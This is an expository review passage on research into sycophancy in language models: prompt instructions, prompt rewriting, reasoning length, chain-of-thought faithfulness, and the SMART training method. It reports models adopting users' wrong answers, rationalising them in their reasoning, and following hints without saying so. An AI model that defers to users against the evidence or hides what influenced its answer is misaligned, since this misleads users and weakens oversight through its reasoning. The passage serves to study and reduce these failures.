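An instruction not to follow a user's unsupported guess can help if the model already recognises such guesses and follows them only because nothing in the prompt discourages it. The instruction can't help a model that doesn't recognise them, and it may make a model distrust everything the user writes.

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, tested a mild version of this defence on LLaMA-2-70B-chat. In their 200 trivia prompts, an unsure user suggested the right answer, suggested a wrong one, or doubted the right one. Adding "Answer in an unbiased way" raised accuracy from 62.8% to 71.7%, against 82.0% with no remark from the user. Even with the instruction, the model was right 92% of the time when the suggestion was right and only 38% of the time when it was wrong.

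*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger instruction on newer models. It took 12,165 yes/no questions from Chinese search queries and asked each one twice, once with a correct user belief and once with a wrong one. The instruction told the model not to go along with the user's view unless it was true. The models could also answer "uncertain", which didn't count as correct. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and each gap is accuracy with a correct belief minus accuracy with a wrong one.

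| Model and reasoning mode | No belief | Correct / wrong belief | Gap | Same, with instruction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, off | 53.3 | 57.0 / 51.7 | +5.3 | 55.9 / 54.4 | +1.5 |
| Qwen, on | 61.3 | 71.0 / 56.1 | +14.9 | 64.4 / 63.3 | +1.1 |
| DeepSeek, off | 51.5 | 48.1 / 47.4 | +0.7 | 44.8 / 47.3 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek, on | 56.7 | 63.9 / 54.8 | +9.1 | 57.2 / 51.6 | +5.6 |
| Doubao, off | 44.3 | 52.7 / 42.1 | +10.6 | 42.5 / 37.8 | +4.7 |
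| Doubao, on | 62.8 | 73.1 / 63.0 | +10.1 | 69.5 / 58.5 | +11.0 |

With reasoning, the instruction brought Qwen close to cue invariance. Its accuracy rose by 7.2 points when the user was wrong and fell by 6.6 when the user was right, a trade-off similar to that of consistency training. Doubao with reasoning became less accurate in both cases, and the gap between them remained. Without reasoning, Doubao's gap halved, but the model answered "uncertain" to about half the questions instead of a third. The warning about the user may not have caused this, because the prompt also explained when "uncertain" is the right answer. Liu and colleagues did not test those rules on questions without a stated user belief.

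Other instructions have worked less well. Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, but this had no measurable effect on how often it gave in or corrected itself. Shapira and colleagues tried warnings about users, but these also weakened the response to credible sources.

### Rewriting the prompt

Weston and Sukhbaatar's System 2 Attention method removes the cue instead of warning the model against it. The model first copies out the parts of the prompt that are relevant and free of the user's opinion, then answers from that copy alone. For the melting-point question, the copy would contain the question and its options but not "I believe the answer is B".

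This raised accuracy on the trivia prompts to 80.3%, which with 200 prompts is indistinguishable from the 82.0% the model scored when the prompts contained no remark. When the model could still see the original prompt next to the copy, accuracy was only 74.5%. The model also stopped benefiting from correct suggestions.

Rewriting may delete evidence along with the cue. Suppose the user writes, "I think it's tungsten, because my handbook gives 3,422 °C." A model that tries to remove the opinion may also remove the figure, and the second step can't recover it. The trivia prompts contained no such evidence. Weston and Sukhbaatar's mathematics problems are a partial check, since deleting a needed number would spoil the answer. On problems with an irrelevant sentence on the same topic, rewriting raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%, so the model must usually have kept what it needed. But a number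 in a word problem is easier to recognise as relevant than a reason given with an opinion.

Weston and Sukhbaatar suggest training the model later to give the improved answer directly from the original prompt. This would closely resemble BCT, except that the model would write the clean prompt itself. If its rewrite deleted evidence, the model would learn to ignore that evidence.

### Room to reason after an objection

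Lee tested the effect of reasoning by limiting how much a model could write after a user's objection. The model first chose one of four options without reasoning. After the usual "Are you sure?", it replied freely up to the limit, and Lee recorded which option it now favoured. All figures are percentages except those in the last column, which are in points. ARC is a set of school science questions.

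| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Cave rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4 | 12.3 | −1.3 |
| | 1,024 | 13.6 | 43.2 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0 | 21.8 | −2.6 |
| | 1,024 | 12.6 | 43.1 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6 | 21.3 | −0.1 |
| | 1,024 | 3.6 | 49.6 | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 16.9 | 27.3 | +1.2 |
| | 1,024 | 19.7 | 33.7 | +2.2 |

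With the short limit, Qwen3-4B corrected about 42 of its 342 errors on MMLU and lost about 55 of its 658 right answers. With the long limit, it corrected about 147 and lost about 90. The longer limit raised the break-even point from 59% to 76%, above the model's initial accuracy of 66%.

Lee concludes that the tension between resisting pushback and accepting correction arises partly because models are cut off before they finish reasoning. Qwen3-4B's median reply under the long limit was 396 tokens, so a 96-token limit forces it to give most answers mid-reasoning. Lee also trained a classifier on the models' activations just before the reply, to distinguish wrong answers that the model kept from wrong answers that it corrected. The classifier helped predict which *right* answers the model would abandon when replies were short, even after Lee accounted for the model's confidence, but it added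 nothing when replies were long. The activations were the same in both cases, so the reasoning must have separated correcting wrong answers from abandoning right ones.

Models do seem to correct themselves considerably more often when they can write longer replies. But they gave their first answers without reasoning, so the reply was their first chance to think. Qwen3-4B might have gained just as much from "Take your time and answer again", and Lee did not run that control. Longer replies made only Qwen3-8B give in less, and only by 0.4 points. OLMo-2 7B never changed its answer when it had to respond at once, but it abandoned a fifth of its right answers when it had room to write, and it opened 80% of those replies with a concession.

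The trade-off in Lee's experiment also differs from the one Ma and colleagues found in training. "Are you sure?" contains no evidence, so the correction rate measures how well a model repairs its own mistakes. It is unknown whether longer replies would have kept Ma and colleagues' models from ignoring reference notes. In Lee's steering test, preventing caving also prevented nearly all correction, but the model had to answer without reasoning, so it is unknown whether longer replies would have changed that result. Lee's experiment used models with at most 8 billion parameters, switched off their built-in reasoning mode, and tested only one kind of objection.

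### Where longer reasoning helps

The best evidence that reasoning helps current models resist cues comes from questions where the model can check the user's claim. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had a user insist on a wrong answer for three turns. They tested eight models with reasoning off, then retested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna at maximum reasoning. Their logic puzzles varied in how many clues a model had to combine to refute the user's answer. Without reasoning, the models ended up adopting that answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough and 29.7% when at least four were needed. On the harder puzzles, maximum reasoning reduced the rate from 19.2% in one model and 12.5% in the other to zero in both.

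With reasoning on, the models probably stopped giving in because they could solve the puzzles. With reasoning off, they conceded in 35.5% of conversations about hard puzzles they couldn't solve and in 3.5% of conversations about hard puzzles they could. So reasoning may change what a model knows more than how it treats the user. This kind of resistance is good because a model that has worked out the answer can also recognise when the user is right, though the experiment didn't test this because the user was always wrong.

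Asking a model to think step by step has a similar but weaker effect. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with step-by-step ones in six mostly older models. On questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly without a suggestion, it adopted a user's wrong suggestion 38.3% of the time when it answered directly and 8.2% of the time when it reasoned first. Reasoning first helped five of the six models but made Claude 3.5 Sonnet worse, raising its rate from 8.1% to 17.2%.

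When the models did follow the cue, they often used their reasoning to justify it. On factual questions, the reasoning most commonly supported a different answer, or none, and then jumped to the suggested one at the end. Less often, the models invented a fact or made a calculation error that led to the user's answer. On questions without a right answer, they tended to list only the advantages of the option the user preferred.

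Reasoning seems less likely to help when the model has nothing to check. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models 30 management decisions designed to trigger six biases, including anchoring and framing. The reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning, and bias did not reliably fall as they reasoned more. However, the amount of reasoning varied only within a narrow range. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 620 tokens on average and GPT-5.1 used 118, even when allowed up to 8,192.

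Of the six biases, only anchoring ran in the usual human direction. Framing reliably ran the other way, and as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 reasoned more, their overall scores moved slightly further from the human pattern. The models could be overcorrecting, by recognising a textbook bias and adjusting too far the other way, but the experiment can't confirm that.

Kraishan had more success with an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. It lowered anchoring on all five items that tested for it, though with so few items the result narrowly misses statistical significance. Restating a number might make a model consider where it came from, or it might weaken the number's influence whatever the source. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses a design that could distinguish these two effects. The same high and low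 anchors come from either a random-number generator or a "reliable reference source". *Source selectivity* is the anchoring index for the reliable source minus the index for the random one. A remedy that lowers both indices by 0.2 leaves this difference unchanged, so it hasn't made the model more selective.

On factual questions that a model can't answer from memory, reasoning can strengthen a cue's effect. In Liu and colleagues' results, switching reasoning on widened the gap between correct and wrong user beliefs from 5.3 to 14.9 points for Qwen and from 0.7 to 9.1 for DeepSeek. One reason is that the models said "uncertain" less often. With reasoning on, Qwen was uncertain about 9.5% of the questions when the user expressed no belief. When the user expressed a wrong belief, Qwen gave the user's wrong answer to 56.1% of those questions. It seems that models often adopt the user's guess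 when their reasoning doesn't settle the question.

Simply comparing long and short reasoning can mislead. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies the related problem of a model's own values biasing its estimates, found less bias in longer reasoning for most models, including on eight of nine estimation questions for Claude Opus 4.7. But the models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the side they disfavoured, which could produce the correlation even if length had no effect on bias. For user suggestions, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, found no consistent relation between reasoning length and following the cue in five models that reason about images.

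For cases in which a model had given in to every kind of pressure, they also replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure. The model then answered again with the user's claim still in the prompt. This restored 79.2% of the right answers on mathematics problems but only 31.4% on yes/no questions about pathology images. The content of the reasoning matters when the answer has to be derived, but when the answer depends on a quick reading of an image, the model can still defer to the user even when its reasoning soundly supports the opposite answer.

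### How often the reasoning mentions the cue

Even when reasoning doesn't stop a model from following a cue, it might reveal that the model followed it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 exam questions with six kinds of hint towards a wrong answer. Averaged over the hints, the models switched to the hinted answer on 20.2% to 44.6% of questions. A judge model found that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of those cases overall, and in 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. The figure was 53.9% when the hint was an expert's opinion.

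These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. A second method, which first searched for phrases such as "the professor said", gave a rate of 97.3% when the cue was an expert's opinion. So the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases the judge did not think they had admitted to relying on him.

A reader who sees only the final answer learns much less about the influence of hints than one who also sees the reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), models followed a hint in 10,506 answers. They mentioned the hint only in their reasoning in 55.4% of these cases, in both the reasoning and the visible answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. BCT can make models mention hints even less often.

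More reasoning isn't a reliable defence against cues. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often models followed a preference cue without mentioning it. This rate fell with greater reasoning effort in both sizes of GPT-OSS. It also fell in DeepSeek V4 Flash, but mainly for cues from the user. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling showed no such pattern. A lower rate can mean that a model follows the cue less often or that it mentions the cue more often.

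### SMART: training the reasoning itself

*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), which examined four small reasoning models, reports that agreement with a wrong suggestion develops gradually during the reasoning. If so, a developer could train the model to take better reasoning steps. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* does this with a two-stage method called SMART.

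The first stage uses *Monte Carlo tree search* to collect examples of reasoning. Each node of the tree is a partly written argument, and each branch is a possible next step. The search repeatedly picks a promising node, extends it, completes the argument, checks whether the answer is right, and updates the estimated value of every step on that path.

The model's uncertainty determines how widely the tree branches. At each node, the search takes the most probable first tokens for the next step until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9, and grows one branch from each. If the top tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.1, it grows three branches. If the top one has 0.95, it grows only one. To decide which existing branch to follow, it picks the step $a$ with the highest value of

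$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{1+N(s,a)}}\,\big[1 + \lambda H(s)\big].$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average reward after taking step $a$ from node $s$, and $N$ counts earlier visits. The square root favours steps that the search has seldom tried. $H(s)$ is the model's uncertainty about the next token, and the search explores more where this is higher. The constant $c$ sets the overall amount of exploration, and $\lambda$ is 0.2.

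Each reasoning step earns a *progress reward* equal to the drop in the model's uncertainty about the answer, and a complete argument earns a further 1 if its answer is right. Suppose the model is split evenly between platinum and tungsten, which is one bit of uncertainty. After it writes down the two melting points, it gives tungsten a 90% probability, which leaves 0.47 bits. That step earns 0.53 before the researchers rescale the rewards within each path.

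This version of the progress reward measures only how much a step reduces uncertainty, so it can also reward rationalisation. If the step had been "the user is probably right" and the probability of platinum had risen to 90%, uncertainty would have fallen by the same 0.53 bits. Distinguishing sound reasoning from rationalisation therefore depends on the reward for a correct final answer.

In the second stage, the model trains on the collected arguments with reinforcement learning. As in GRPO, steps with a positive advantage become more likely, but the advantage is calculated differently. It is the progress from that step on, plus the final reward, minus the average reward the model could expect at that step.

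The researchers applied SMART to LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the results for Qwen in per cent. The last column comes from the overcorrection test, in which an unsure user suggests the correct answer to each of 1,000 questions that the model had first answered wrongly.

| Method | Accuracy after an objection | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion | Accepts a correct suggestion |
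|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no cue | 57.8 | 56.7 | – |
| Untrained, with cue | 13.2 | 11.5 | – |
| Prompt to think step by step | 14.8 | 7.5 | 73.3 |
| SFT against sycophancy | – | 21.6 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 45.2 | 37.0 | 50.2 |
| SMART | 59.6 | 50.3 | 79.6 |

SMART brought accuracy under pressure close to its level without a cue. SFT on the same collected arguments reached 39.4% accuracy after an objection and 32.8% with a wrong suggestion, so the reinforcement learning contributed a good deal. The three models accepted 64.8% to 79.6% of correct suggestions after SMART, compared with 27.4% to 46.7% after SFT against sycophancy.

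Thinking step by step also led the models to accept between 60.9% and 75.2% of correct suggestions, but it barely helped against wrong ones and sometimes made matters worse. The researchers attribute this to the model working the user's suggestion into its argument and then rationalising it, so reasoning helps or hurts depending on whether the suggestion is right. The pattern was clearest in LLaMA2, which accepted 75.2% of correct suggestions but had an accuracy of 4.2% when the suggestion was wrong. Prompting a model to think step by step does not reward it for testing the suggestion, and these models may have been too weak to test it. That could be why Feng and colleagues, who used mostly newer models, found that step-by-step reasoning helped.

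The low acceptance rates after SFT don't show that the model became stubborn or contrarian, although the researchers take them as a sign of overcorrection. On questions the model had got wrong, a cue-invariant model would give the correct answer only when a fresh attempt happened to succeed. By that standard, a model that accepts 27% to 47% of the suggestions probably still follows cues.

SMART's high acceptance rate is desirable only if the model checks the suggestions. Its resistance to wrong suggestions suggests that it does, since the step-by-step prompt produced acceptance without resistance. But that resistance was measured on a different set of questions, including many that the model could answer alone. SMART may have taught the model to keep answers it knows and still defer when it doesn't know. Suggesting wrong answers on the 1,000 questions used to measure acceptance would show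 whether it defers in those cases.

The learned habit transfers only in part. LLaMA2's accuracy fell from 51.6% with the objection wording used in training to 38.9% when the researchers reworded it as "I am not sure, but I think your answer is incorrect". A version trained only on objections scored 35.2% against wrong suggestions, compared with 48.4% in the main experiment and 14.2% for GRPO in the same transfer test. Scores in coding, general knowledge and arithmetic fell by only 0.6 to 2.9 points.
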